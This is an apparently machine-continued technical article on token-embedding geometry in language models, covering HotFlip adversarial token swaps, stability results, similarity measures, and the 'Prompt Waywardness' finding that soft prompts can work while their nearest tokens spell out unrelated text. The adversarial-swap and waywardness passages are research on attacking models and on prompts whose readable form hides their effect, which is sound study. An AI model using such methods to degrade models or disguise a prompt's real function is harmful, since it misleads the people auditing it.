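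To see which parts of the network transmitted the effect of altering a passage, Chan and colleagues ran GPT-2 on the altered passage but restored the output that one attention head (one of the parallel attention computations within a layer) had produced on the original. Restoring a head tended to help more if the head was good at copying, that is, at raising the probability of the tokens it attends to. For random token swaps, the rank correlation between copying and recovered loss was 0.74, and 0.73 after allowing for each head's layer and size. Heads that copy well may also be influential in other ways, so the correlation does not establish that copying is responsible, but it suggests one route by which a change to a single token can affect later predictions.

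Chan and colleagues also compared random swaps with swaps chosen by gradient, using a method known as HotFlip. At a given position, HotFlip estimates the effect of replacing the vector v with another token's vector w as

g·(w − v)

It does this for the whole vocabulary, then runs the model on the 50 most promising tokens and keeps the most damaging one. With up to 30% of tokens changed, this raised GPT-2's loss to 11.03, while random swaps at the same positions raised it to 8.52. The chosen swaps also changed the network's internal activations more. The loss on the unchanged text was 3.92, so the chosen swaps increased it by 7.1 and the random swaps by 4.6, a difference of only about one and a half times.

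This is far from a factor of 100, but the conditions are very different. A swap moves a vector all the way to another token, which may be too far for a first-order estimate to work, and the vocabulary limits the directions it can move in. Chan and colleagues' tests suggest that the estimate is poor over such distances. When HotFlip tried only the token with the best estimate, the loss reached just 8.91. The loss rose above 11 only when HotFlip tried many candidates on the model. HotFlip rejects a swap that doesn't raise the loss, so the version with one candidate may also have changed fewer tokens.

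### Why models are also stable

The computations inside a transformer are continuous, so a small enough movement changes the output as little as desired. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result for models that read from left to right and whose position information stays within fixed bounds, as in rotary embedding. For any tolerance, some fixed share of a prompt's tokens, regardless of the prompt's length, can change without moving the output probabilities by more than that tolerance, provided the last token stays the same.

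The theorem concerns how many tokens change, whereas gradient descent moves every vector by a small amount. A lemma in the proof covers small movements. If the last vector and nearly all the others entering a layer move less than a certain distance, then nearly all the vectors leaving it stay within the tolerance. But the proof doesn't give that distance for any actual model, and it could be far shorter than the movements in the "bark" experiment. A continuous function can still be very steep. If the gradient has length 1,000, a movement of 0.001 along it changes the loss by about 1.

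Pasten and colleagues also tested how stable real models are by giving several of them a row of 190 zeros to continue, then changing some of the zeros at random. Changing one zero never changed the predicted next token in 100 trials, and almost all the models were still unaffected after nine changes. Changes near the end of the row mattered most, and early changes had almost no effect. This setting favours stability because attention can average over many identical tokens. In the seven-word "bark" sentence, by contrast, each word is 14% of the text, and Pena moved all seven.

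Stability can also be a fault, because a small change to the input sometimes changes the correct answer. In a second test, Pasten and colleagues changed one token in each of 100 short Python programs so that the code would no longer run, and asked models whether it contained a syntax error. Llama-3-8B-Instruct responded to the change in only 21% of cases, and Microsoft's phi-4 gave the same answer every time. The theorem implies a related limit, which they call isolation. A model that has learned to continue an endless row of zeros can't also learn every pattern in which a 1 appears at regular intervals. If the 1s are far enough apart, the two texts are too similar for the model to predict different continuations.

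Other evidence for stability comes from points between token embeddings. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, moved a vector in a straight line from "apples" to "bananas" and put it into questions for six models, including Llama 3 and Mistral. The points between the two words did not appear in training. As the vector moved, Llama 3's answer to whether the thing was red shifted smoothly from "yes" to "no", while its answer to whether it was a fruit stayed "yes".

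Llama 3 was asked for the fruit's most common colour at points along the line between apples and bananas. It answered "green" near the middle and gave other colours at the two ends. Gemma 1 and Mistral did the same, and Gemma 2 did so in part. Marro and colleagues conclude that these models represent a fruit between apples and bananas that is neither red nor yellow. A simpler explanation is possible, because both apples and bananas can be green. Suppose a model gives apples probabilities of 0.65 for red, 0.30 for green and 0.05 for yellow, and gives bananas the same probabilities with red and yellow exchanged. If the scores before the softmax change linearly along the line, the midpoint has 0.45 for green and 0.27 for each of the other two. Green is then the most likely answer at the midpoint, although it is second for both fruits, and the model needs no concept of a new fruit to produce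 it.

In a broader test, Marro and colleagues used 50 pairs of objects, with four yes-or-no questions for each pair, and divided each line into 40 steps. Their score was the steepest change in the answer along the line divided by the answer's total range. An even change would score 1, and a change contained in one step would score about 40. Even along these lines, the answer changed more sharply in Llama 2 and Gemma 2 than in the other models.

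Each line between two words also tests only one direction. The model's output can change gradually along that line but sharply in other directions, and gradient descent follows the directions of sharp change. A smooth path from "apples" to "bananas" therefore doesn't rule out a large change in the answer after a much shorter move in another direction.

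## What distance and cosine similarity measure between token vectors

Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can help to interpret an optimised vector only if they are meaningful between ordinary tokens, which they are to some extent. Related words tend to be neighbours in embedding space, but so do words with similar spelling or frequency. The positions of tokens that rarely appeared in training have little to do with their meaning, and cosine similarity also depends on where the origin is.

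### Neighbours with related meanings

Some of the clearest evidence comes from multilingual models. In *Hyperpolyglot LLMs*, Wen-Yi and Mimno (2023) found that the 50 nearest neighbours of a token in Google's mT5 came from an average of 7.61 writing systems. The neighbours were often translations of the token, although mT5 wasn't trained on texts matched with their translations. In XLM-RoBERTa, tokens instead group by writing system, and a flat boundary separates one script from another with an average accuracy of 99.2%.

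In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) asked whether models of different sizes from the same family arrange their vocabulary alike. They took 20,000 tokens, computed the cosine similarity of every pair in each model, and correlated the results between models. The correlations were mostly high for GPT-2 and low for Gemma 2. The larger Llama 3 models have separate input and output matrices, and only their output matrices correlated highly with those of other model sizes.

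Immediate neighbourhoods were more consistent across models. Lee and colleagues wrote each token vector as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours and compared the weights between models. Most tokens had similar weights, even in Llama 3's input matrices. Two models can therefore have similar neighbourhoods around most tokens even when the overall layouts of their vocabularies differ.

Only some tokens have coherent neighbours. In GPT-2 Medium, the neighbours of "Nissan" include "Mazda", "Hyundai" and "Toyota", and those of "56" include "57", "58" and "54". But the fragment "acial" has "racial" and "acebook" nearby, and "oit" has "Ire", "mathemat" and "yip". Lee and colleagues found a rough way to tell such cases apart. They counted how many independent directions account for 95% of the variation among a token's 1,200 nearest neighbours. The count was 508 for "56", 599 for "Nissan" and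 635 for "oit", against about 605 for a random vector. Tokens below the random level tended to have coherent neighbours. Lee and colleagues also conclude that token vectors lie on a lower-dimensional surface, but the evidence is weaker, since 508 isn't far below 605.

Distances also match human judgements to some extent. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, compared distances between input vectors in Pythia-12B and OLMo-7B with human word-similarity ratings. The match with one set of ratings reached roughly its final level within 10,000 training steps. Their main measure compares only the rank order of two vectors' coordinates, because a few very large coordinates can dominate other measures while hardly affecting the model's behaviour. Here, Euclidean distance and cosine similarity gave nearly the same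 results as the rank-based measure.

Spelling also affects how close token vectors are to each other. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reports that tokens with similar spelling cluster together in all six trained models it examined.

### Input vectors and output vectors

A model uses vectors both to take in tokens and to score them as possible predictions. Bertolotti and Cazzola (2024), in *By Tying Embeddings You Are Assuming the Distributional Hypothesis*, argue that a different kind of similarity matters for each use. In "the ? of water is half empty", the missing word is probably "glass", and changing "empty" to "full" hardly affects that, so "empty" and "full" should have similar input vectors. In "the glass of water is half ?", both words are about equally likely to fill the blank, so they should also have similar output vectors.

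The two kinds of similarity match in this example, but they don't always. A rare word and its common synonym have the same effect on the rest of a sentence, so their input vectors should be close, but their output vectors should differ because the model has to predict the common word more often. "Empty" and "full" can also be close neighbours although they are opposites, like "good" and "bad" in Miyato and colleagues' ordinary classifier.

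Bertolotti and Cazzola's proof for output vectors considers two tokens, with output vectors u and v, that are equally likely in every context. Their scores h·u and h·v must be equal for every final vector h that the network produces, so h·(u − v) = 0. If those final vectors span the space, u must equal v.

Bertolotti and Cazzola's theorem for input vectors is much weaker than they suggest. It covers a network with a single attention layer and limits the distance between two equivalent tokens to at most twice the size of a matrix that contains one of their vectors as a row. But the distance between any two vectors is at most the sum of their lengths, and by the usual definitions a matrix is at least as large as each of its rows, so unrelated tokens satisfy the same limit. Better support comes from the informal argument and from small experiments on an artificial puzzle with two symbols for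 zero, one nine times as common as the other. They report that their experiments support the theory.

Many models use one table for both input and output, which is called weight tying. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) tested which use has more influence on the shared table. They compared the shared table of one OLMo-1B model with the separate input and output tables of another. Because separately trained models have unrelated coordinates, the researchers first fitted a linear map between the tables in each comparison. The average cosine similarity between matching tokens was then 0.719 for the output table and 0.525 for the input table. For GPT-Neo and Pythia, a similar pair, the averages were 0.637 and 0.507.

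The same measure can therefore reflect different things in two models from the same family. Llama-3.2-1B, the model in Pena's second experiment, uses one table for both input and output, while the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 uses separate ones. In the smaller model, nearness probably depends more on which tokens can fill the same blank.

Input tables that are separate from the output table also change slowly during training. Lopardo and colleagues found that after 20,000 training steps, the input vectors of the OLMo-1B model with separate tables still had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 to their random starting values, compared with 0.56 for the output vectors. This was early in training, but Papadimitriou and Prince found that the vectors of rare words keep some trace of their random start even at the end. Part of the distance between two rare tokens may therefore be left over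 from random initialisation. This might also help explain why the input matrices of the larger Llama 3 models correlate so poorly with those of other sizes.

### Frequency and under-trained tokens

How often a token appears in the training text also affects its vector, but not in the same way in every model. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier findings that frequent tokens have much shorter vectors than rare ones. In the shared table of OLMo-1B, Lopardo and colleagues found that length rises with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and falls for the most common tokens. In *Lost in Interpolation* (2026), the token vectors of a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right, have almost the same length across four orders of magnitude of frequency rank. Papadimitriou and Prince found that frequency also affects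 distances between words, with words of similar frequency moving closer together long after the match with human judgements has settled.

Cosine similarity between vectors inside the network also varies with word frequency. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) compares a word's vectors in pairs of sentences where it has the same meaning. Each doubling of the word's frequency lowers the expected cosine similarity by about 0.01, so a word 1,000 times as common as another scores about 0.1 lower. These vectors already include context, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to token vectors.

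Some tokens hardly appear in training. The tokeniser usually learns its vocabulary from a different collection of text, so it may have a token for a username that never appears in the model's training data. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents a way to find such tokens from a model's weights. If the input table is separate from the output table, a vector changes only when its token appears in the text, apart from weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly during training. An unseen token's vector therefore stays at its starting length, which is usually short, or shrinks towards zero. If the input and output share a table, every training step makes unseen tokens less likely as predictions. This pushes their vectors the same way, so they end up pointing in a similar direction.

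Land and Bartolo checked their candidates by asking the model to repeat them, and counted a token as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1%. They confirmed 556 of the 2,540 candidates in Llama 3 8B and 67 of 999 in GPT-2 XL. Under-trained tokens typically make up 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary.

Even this small share can distort a search for nearest tokens. Suppose that an under-trained token lies exactly at the origin. A vector of length r is then at distance r from it. An ordinary token of length L, with cosine similarity c to the vector, is at distance

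√(r² + L² − 2rLc)

which is greater than r whenever L > 2rc. If the vector and the ordinary tokens all have the same length, the under-trained token is the nearest unless some ordinary token has a cosine similarity above 0.5. A vector that has only moved a little way from a real token easily meets this condition, but a random vector almost never does. Cosine similarity avoids this problem but creates another, because the direction of a vector with almost no length depends on tiny leftover numbers.

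Pena suspected that "junk" tokens caused the nearest tokens to change in the Llama experiment. Llama-3.2-1B uses the same table for its input and output embeddings, so its under-trained tokens are more likely to lie along a common direction than at the origin. Counting how many of the nearest tokens were under-trained would test Pena's explanation.

### A shared offset

Cosine similarity measures angles from the origin, and the origin may lie far outside the cloud of token vectors. Nanda (2023) reported an extreme case in *Mech Interp Puzzle 1*, where random pairs of token vectors in the smallest GPT-Neo model have an average cosine similarity above 0.9. The average in GPT-2 Small is about 0.3.

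GPT-Neo's tokens aren't nearly synonymous. Their vectors have a very large average, m, and each token adds a smaller deviation d of its own. If the deviations are equally long and at right angles to m and to each other, two tokens have a cosine similarity of

‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + ‖d‖²)

which is the square of each token's cosine similarity to m. Nanda found that the latter is typically about 0.95, and 0.95² is 0.90. Subtracting m from every vector removes the effect. Two tokens at 0.93, for example, would drop to about 0.28. Euclidean distances don't change, because subtracting the same vector from both points leaves the difference between them as it was. Nanda usually subtracts the average for this reason, and suggests that GPT-Neo may use the large average to control how normalisation scales its vectors.

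Offsets vary a great deal, even between two sizes of one model. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) found that the average cosine similarity of the input vectors was positive in all 13 older models it measured. Some of the results follow.

| Model | Average cosine similarity of two tokens | Average vector length |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.53 | 1.66 |
| BERT base (uncased) | 0.44 | 1.40 |
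| GPT-2 Small | 0.27 | 3.96 |
| RoBERTa large | 0.32 | 4.32 |
| RoBERTa base | 0.02 | 3.63 |
| T5 large | 0.12 | 457 |

More recent models have much smaller offsets. *LLaCO* (2026) reports average cosine similarities between 0.016 and 0.030 for eight models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, without subtracting the offset. A cosine similarity of 0.3 is ordinary for two tokens in GPT-2 but at least ten times the average in Llama-3.1-8B. Euclidean distances are also hard to compare between models. A movement of 0.8 is more than half the length of a typical BERT vector but less than 0.2% of the length of a typical T5 large vector.

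An offset shared by all token vectors doesn't distinguish one token from another, but the model may still depend on it. In *Language Models Can be Efficiently Steered via Minimal Embedding Layer Transformations*, Tavares, Semedo and colleagues (2025) trained a single vector and added it to every token vector in the input, leaving the model's weights unchanged. With this vector of 2,304 trained numbers, Gemma 2 2B's score on Czech–English translation, measured by overlap with reference translations, rose from 6.04 to 23.95.

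The distance between any two tokens was exactly the same before and after. Much of the gain may come from the model learning when to stop, because its original translations needed about seven corrections per reference word, which suggests they were far too long. Either way, the result shows that distances between tokens don't capture everything about the input vectors that affects the model.

### The rescaling argument

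*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) raises a more general objection, based on models that recommend items such as films. Such a model gives each user and each item a vector and predicts the user's interest in the item from the dot product of the two. If the user vectors are the rows of a matrix P and the item vectors are the rows of a matrix B, the predictions are PBᵀ.

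Now multiply each dimension of the user vectors by some number, and divide the same dimension of the item vectors by it. If D is the diagonal matrix that holds these numbers, then

(PD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = P D D⁻¹ Bᵀ = P Bᵀ

so every prediction stays the same. But the angles between items change. A small example has one user and two items.

| Version | User | Item 1 | Item 2 | Predictions | Cosine between items |
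|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| First dimension of items tripled | (2/3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | 3 and 1 | 0.8 |
| Second dimension of items tripled | (2, 1/3) | (1, 3) | (1, −3) | 3 and 1 | −0.8 |

By cosine similarity, the items are unrelated, similar or nearly opposite, depending on a choice that doesn't affect any prediction. Euclidean distance also depends on this choice, and is 2 in the first two versions and 6 in the third.

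Whether training leaves the choice of D open depends on how it penalises large values. Steck and colleagues show that a penalty on the product of the matrices leaves D free. In one special case, a permissible D makes the cosine similarity of every pair of different items zero. Penalising each matrix separately, which resembles weight decay, fixes the scale and makes the cosines unique, but they point out that these cosines don't necessarily reflect meaning best.

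Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the fault lies in the training. If training keeps every item vector at length 1, Bouhsine argues, rescaling would break that rule, so the ambiguity disappears. Normalising the vectors afterwards doesn't help, because the arbitrary scale has already affected their directions. Among vectors of length 1, the two measures also agree on which neighbours are nearest, since

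‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2 cos(x, y)

Bouhsine's proof that the ambiguity disappears has a gap, because stretching one dimension can make up for shrinking another. For the two items from the table at length 1, multiplying their squared first coordinates by 1.5 and halving their squared second coordinates keeps both lengths at 1 but raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.5. With many more items than dimensions, the stretching and shrinking are unlikely to cancel out for every item, so the practical advice probably holds.

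Token vectors in a language model don't usually have a fixed length during training, so Bouhsine's remedy doesn't cover them. But Steck and colleagues' argument doesn't apply exactly to them either, and they say only that they expect similar or larger problems in deep networks. To rescale one dimension of a transformer, we would have to rescale it in the embedding matrix and in everything the layers add, then reverse the change in every matrix applied to the result. Normalisation prevents this reversal from cancelling exactly, because rescaling one dimension changes the size that normalisation divides by.

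In models such as GPT-2, adding the same number to every coordinate of every token vector changes the cosine similarities between tokens but not the model's predictions. These models subtract the mean of a vector's coordinates before each layer reads it, which removes the added number. GPT-2 also uses the token vectors to compute its output scores, but there the addition shifts every token's score equally, which doesn't affect the softmax. If GPT-2 Small's vectors have coordinates that average about zero, adding 0.5 to each of the 768 coordinates would raise the average cosine similarity from 0.27 to about 0.94. Llama models don't subtract the mean, so the same addition can change their predictions.

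### What happens to length

Most recent models normalise the input to each layer, but not the running total to which the layers add their results. Lee and colleagues write this as

h′ = h + F(h)

where h is the vector at one position and F is everything a layer computes from it, including the normalisation. The running total is called the residual stream, and it starts as the token vector.

If a token vector doubles in length, the first attention layer in a Llama model receives the same normalised input and so computes the same result, but the model adds that result to a vector twice as long. If the layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the token vector, a token vector of length 1 turns by 45 degrees and one of length 10 turns by less than 6. The length of a token vector therefore affects how much the first layers change its direction. In GPT-2, length matters even before the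 first normalisation, because the model adds a position vector to the token vector before that step. Length has no such effect in ModernBERT, which normalises the token vector right after the lookup, before it enters the residual stream.

Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, even though length affects the residual stream. Euclidean distance counts a change in length as much as an equally large change in direction, but the first attention layer responds only to direction. For an optimised vector in a model like Llama, it is therefore more informative to report the change in length and the angle separately.

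### Why most tokens are far apart

Two random vectors with many dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles because most of the terms in their dot product cancel, as they do in the dot product of a random step and the gradient. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) gives the same 1/√n scaling for cosine similarity in n dimensions, which is about 0.016 for vectors with 4,096 dimensions.

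Only n vectors in an n-dimensional space can be exactly at right angles to each other, but far more fit if the angles only have to be close to 90 degrees. Luisto uses the example of cosine similarities between −0.1 and 0.1, which correspond to angles between about 84 and 96 degrees. Luisto says that at a cosine similarity of 0.1, one vector explains "10%" of the other. Statisticians usually measure explained variation by squared length, which gives only 1%.

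Distances between random points become nearly equal in high dimensions for a similar reason. The squared distance between two points is the sum of one squared difference per coordinate, and a sum of many independent terms varies little compared with its average. If each coordinate follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, two random points in 1,024 dimensions are about 45.3 apart, give or take 1. In two dimensions, they are about 1.8 apart, give or take 0.9, so some pairs are close together and others are far apart.

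Real tokens aren't random, but they share some of this behaviour. Two vectors of length L at right angles are 1.41L apart. If their cosine similarity is 0.5, far above the average in Llama-3.1-8B, they are still L apart. Even closely related tokens can therefore be about 70% as far from each other as unrelated ones. An optimised vector that starts on a token can move 0.5L, over a third of the usual distance between tokens, before a neighbour like this could become nearer. (The highest cosine similarity in a whole vocabulary is larger than a typical one even by chance, so a nearest token needs a stricter comparison than an average pair.)

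### Uneven neighbourhoods

"Nearby" would be easier to define if token vectors lay on a smooth surface, with roughly the same number of neighbours around every point. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested whether they do in GPT-2, Llemma-7B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*.

Their test counts how many tokens lie within a distance r of a given token. On a flat sheet, doubling r gives four times the area, so it should take in about four times as many evenly spread points. On a smooth surface with k dimensions, the count N grows as the kth power of r, so

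log N(r) ≈ k log r + constant

and a graph of log N against log r is a straight line with slope k. If the slope changes significantly at some distance, the surroundings of that token don't fit a smooth surface, which mathematicians call a manifold. Robinson and colleagues also tested a looser description, a fibre bundle, which is roughly a surface with extra variation at every point, like the pile on a carpet. Close up, both the carpet and the pile contribute to the slope, and further away only the carpet does. The slope can therefore fall as r grows, but it shouldn't rise.

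The test rejected the hypothesis of a smooth surface at 68 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, 33 of Llemma's 32,016, 40 of Mistral's 32,016 and 54 of Pythia's 50,254, a little over 0.1% of each vocabulary. Because the test used a strict significance level of 0.001, a token that passes may still have irregular surroundings. At least one token in every model except Pythia also failed the looser test. Many irregular tokens are word fragments, and some, such as "affect" and "monitor", can be either a noun or a verb. Llemma and Mistral share a vocabulary but have different irregular tokens, so training must play a part.

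The slopes may matter more than the rejections, because they concern far more tokens. At short distances in Mistral, a quarter of the tokens have a slope of 9 or less, the median is 48, and a quarter have 220 or more. Searching 10% further finds 2.4 times as many neighbours at a slope of 9 and almost 100 times as many at a slope of 48. The same distance can therefore be close for one token and far for another, so a single cut-off for "nearby" won't work across the vocabulary.

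Some of these neighbourhoods are also quite wide. Robinson and colleagues show that the slope for "$" in GPT-2 changes at distances of 3.8 and 4.0. By Luisto's averages, two typical GPT-2 tokens are about 4.8 apart, so these changes occur at roughly 80% of that distance. An optimised vector that moves much less than this stays in a region with few or no other tokens for the test to count.

Robinson and colleagues predict that prompts containing irregular tokens will produce less stable answers. They support this with a theorem that, under certain conditions, irregularities in the arrangement of tokens persist in the output of almost any transformer. They did not test the prediction on prompts. The irregularities are in the tokens' positions, and the network's output still varies continuously throughout embedding space, including the regions without tokens. Uneven token positions therefore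 make distances hard to interpret, but they don't by themselves make the model's output change abruptly when a vector moves slightly.

### Token vectors made from pictures

A model can also work when how close its input vectors are has nothing to do with meaning. In *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, Bochkov (2025) drew each token in a standard font, scaled the picture to a square of black and white pixels, and turned the pixels into a vector. The square was 32 pixels wide for models with vectors of width 1,024. Bochkov compressed the pictures with a standard statistical method, set every vector to length 1, and then trained transformers on about 9 billion tokens of text without changing the input vectors.

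The largest of these models, with 0.5 billion weights, had almost exactly the same loss curve as an otherwise identical model with ordinary, trainable input vectors. Its later layers must therefore have learned whatever its own input vectors lacked.

Bochkov makes a stronger claim from results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects. The model with pictures scored 22.29 and the ordinary one 11.37, which Bochkov attributes to trainable vectors having to learn spelling and meaning at once. But both models scored below the 25 or so expected from guessing among four options, so the gap may reflect how often each gave an answer in a usable form. The loss curves are better evidence, though only for small models. Many of the tokens were also single characters, which have little meaning to store.

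The experiment shows that a transformer doesn't need its input vectors to carry meaning, though mT5's translations are good evidence that ordinary input vectors often do. In Bochkov's models, a token's neighbours look similar to it in print, so the token nearest to an optimised vector would reflect visual similarity, whatever effect the vector had on the model.

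## Why the nearest word can be made to say anything

Nearest-token projection replaces each vector in a soft prompt with the nearest token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is finite and embedding space is continuous, so every vector in a whole region is replaced by the same token, and a model can respond to some of those vectors quite differently from the token itself. Researchers have searched near the tokens of a chosen text and found soft prompts that make a model classify film reviews well, even though the nearest tokens spell out an instruction for some other task.

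### The region around each token

For a vector p and token vectors e₁ … e_V, the Euclidean version of the projection is

token(p) = argminᵥ ‖p − eᵥ‖

which picks the token v whose vector is the shortest distance from p. A soft prompt of 20 vectors gives 20 tokens, one for each position.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use this rule to generate prompts. They turn random numbers into points in one model's embedding space and replace each point with its nearest token. They then give the resulting text to a second model to estimate how often that model produces extremely long or repetitive answers. The second model receives only the text, so it doesn't matter what the original points would have done to the first model. With a soft prompt, however, the model receives the vectors themselves, and the text is only a person's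 reading of them.

A vector p is nearer to token a than to token b when ‖p − a‖² < ‖p − b‖². Multiplying out both sides cancels ‖p‖² and leaves

p·(a − b) > (‖a‖² − ‖b‖²) / 2

The points closer to token a than to token b lie on one side of a flat boundary, which crosses the line from a to b at its midpoint and at a right angle. The points closer to a than to any other token form a's region, called a Voronoi cell. This region is convex, so a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

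If the dot product decides which token is nearest, the condition becomes

p·(a − b) > 0

The boundary has the same slope as before but now passes through the origin. Doubling p or dividing it by 100 leaves it on the same side, so each region is a cone that starts at the origin and extends without limit. Cosine similarity also gives cones, but with different boundaries, because it divides a and b by their lengths.

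The regions can differ a great deal even in two dimensions, as in a vocabulary of four tokens with "red" at (4, 0), "green" at (−2, 3), "blue" at (−2, −3) and "grey" at (1, 0.5).

| Token | Region by Euclidean distance | Region by cosine similarity | Region by dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | unbounded, on the right | wedge of 75° | wedge of 127° |
| green | unbounded, upper left | wedge of 105° | wedge of 117° |
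| blue | unbounded, lower left | wedge of 118° | wedge of 117° |
| grey | triangle around the origin | wedge of 62° | none |

By Euclidean distance, the region of "grey" is a triangle with corners at about (3.6, 6.6), (1.9, −3.3) and (−2.0, 0). By dot product, "grey" has no region, because its vector lies inside the triangle that the other three tokens form:

grey = ½ red + ⅓ green + ⅙ blue

The dot product of any vector with "grey" is therefore the same weighted average of its dot products with the other three, so it can't be larger than the largest of them. Even the vector for "grey" has a dot product of 4 with "red" and only 1.25 with itself.

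Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched the output layers of 150 models for tokens without a region, which can never be the most probable prediction. They found none in the seven language models, including GPT-2, but found some in 13 of the 143 translation models, mostly single characters. GPT-2 uses the same table for input and output, so the result also applies to input vectors read by dot product.

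A token can also have a region but lie outside it. *GRMR* (Wang, Mathioudakis and colleagues, 2020) shows this for points in a database. In the earlier vocabulary of A = (1, 0) and B = (3, 1.5), the nearest token to A by dot product is B, but A is the nearest token to every vector (x, y) with 2x + 1.5y < 0. *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) proves that a vector is almost certain to be its own best match in a high enough dimension, provided that the coordinates are independent and average zero. GPT-2's token vectors don't satisfy this condition because they share a large offset.

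### The waywardness hypothesis

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Waywardness*, asked how little the nearest tokens need to have to do with a soft prompt's task. Their hypothesis covers any model, any task and any text T. Let ℓ(P) be the loss of a soft prompt P on test examples, and let P* be the best soft prompt with as many vectors as T has tokens. The hypothesis is that there is another soft prompt P̃ of that length for which

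|ℓ(P̃) − ℓ(P*)| < Δ and token(P̃) = T

where Δ is small. In other words, P̃ works almost as well as the best soft prompt, but its nearest tokens spell T. The text may be irrelevant to the task or may even contradict it. Khashabi and colleagues call this mismatch waywardness.

The hypothesis is a weak claim unless Δ is small, because even a bad prompt would qualify if Δ were large enough. Khashabi and colleagues allow Δ to vary with the model, the task and the prompt length, so only experiments can show whether it is small in a given case.

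To find such prompts, they added a penalty to the usual loss:

total(P) = ℓ(P) + γ ‖P − E(T)‖² / L

Here ℓ is the loss on the training examples, E(T) contains the token vectors of the chosen text, and L is its number of tokens. The fraction is the average squared distance between a prompt vector and its target token's vector, and γ is the weight on that distance. With γ = 0 this is ordinary prompt tuning. A very large γ keeps the prompt very close to the text and leaves it little freedom to learn the task.

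Most of the experiments used γ = 0.01, which is a fairly mild penalty. Two typical tokens in GPT-2 Small are about 4.8 apart. If every vector moved half that distance, the penalty would be 0.01 × 2.4² ≈ 0.06, and the move would pay for itself if it made the correct answer about 6% more probable. (The main experiments used GPT-2 Large, whose distances may be different.)

Every search began at the token vectors of the chosen text and ran for 2,000 steps. The optimiser therefore looked for a working prompt near that text, and never had to move one towards it from an unrelated starting point. Pena's optimiser started at the "bark" sentence in much the same way.

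### Five tasks and 62 unrelated texts

Khashabi and colleagues used five classification tasks and 62 target texts. Thirty-two of the texts were instructions for other tasks, from the Natural-Instructions collection, and the other 30 were random sentences from the Pile, a large collection of training text. For each combination of task and text, they trained one soft prompt with the penalty and one of the same length without it, and repeated the training with three random seeds.

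| Task | What GPT-2 Large had to decide | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Relative loss | Word overlap with the chosen text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | whether a film review is positive or negative | 92.4% | 91.9% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| SST-5 | which of five grades a film review gives | 50.3% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 94.2% |
| AGNews | which of four topics a news story is about | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.8% | 97.4% |
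| Subj | whether a sentence is subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 1.5% | 95.9% |
| TREC | which of six kinds of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 2.3% | 86.1% |

On four of the tasks, the nearest tokens overlapped with the chosen text by at least 94%, with a relative drop in accuracy of 2% or less. The exception was TREC, and Khashabi and colleagues suggest that effective prompts for TREC may be harder to learn. Their overlap score ignores punctuation and articles and treats different forms of a word as the same, and a score of 94% usually means that one word is wrong.

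One prompt's nearest tokens spelled out an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts, with every word correct, but the prompt sorted news stories by topic with 89.2% accuracy. Another prompt's nearest tokens spelled out a line of C++ code that keeps a number within limits, but the prompt graded film reviews from SST-5 with 50.5% accuracy, about the average without the penalty.

Some of the wrong words were related to the task. In one prompt for SST-5, a sentence ended in "terrible sheep" instead of "passive sheep", and in the C++ code a comma turned into "terrible". Kongsomjit and colleagues list "terrible" as one of the five answers in SST-5, so in both examples the vector had moved from the region of its target token into the region of a word that the task uses. The prompt with "terrible sheep" was also more accurate than the one with the correct ending, at 53.6% against 51.2%, though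 this is only one example.

Averaged over the five tasks, the relative loss in accuracy was about 2.2% for instructions and 0.6% for random sentences. The difference may arise because an instruction for another task still influences the model, and the optimiser has to counteract that influence. But on four of the five tasks, the overlap was also higher for instructions, so part of the extra loss may come from the closer match.

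Khashabi and colleagues also varied γ from 0 to 0.03 on SST-2 and AGNews. As γ rose, overlap increased and accuracy fell, but they could still get an overlap near 100% with a relative loss in accuracy below 1%.

These results support a narrower claim than the hypothesis, which requires an exact match for every possible text. The experiments cover 62 texts and tasks with at most six possible answers, and the matches are mostly close but not perfect. No experiment tests whether a soft prompt for writing a long answer could also have arbitrary nearest tokens.

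### Prompt length, model size and true descriptions

Four-token prompts stayed accurate only when the overlap was below 60%, while prompts of 14 tokens or more came close to 100% with little loss of accuracy. Khashabi and colleagues suggest that a very short prompt can't express enough. Distance probably matters as well. If solving the task takes a movement of a certain total length, each of four vectors has to move almost twice as far as each of 14 (√(14/4) ≈ 1.9), so each is more likely to leave its region. A heavier penalty might have kept the four-token texts intact, but with a greater loss of accuracy.

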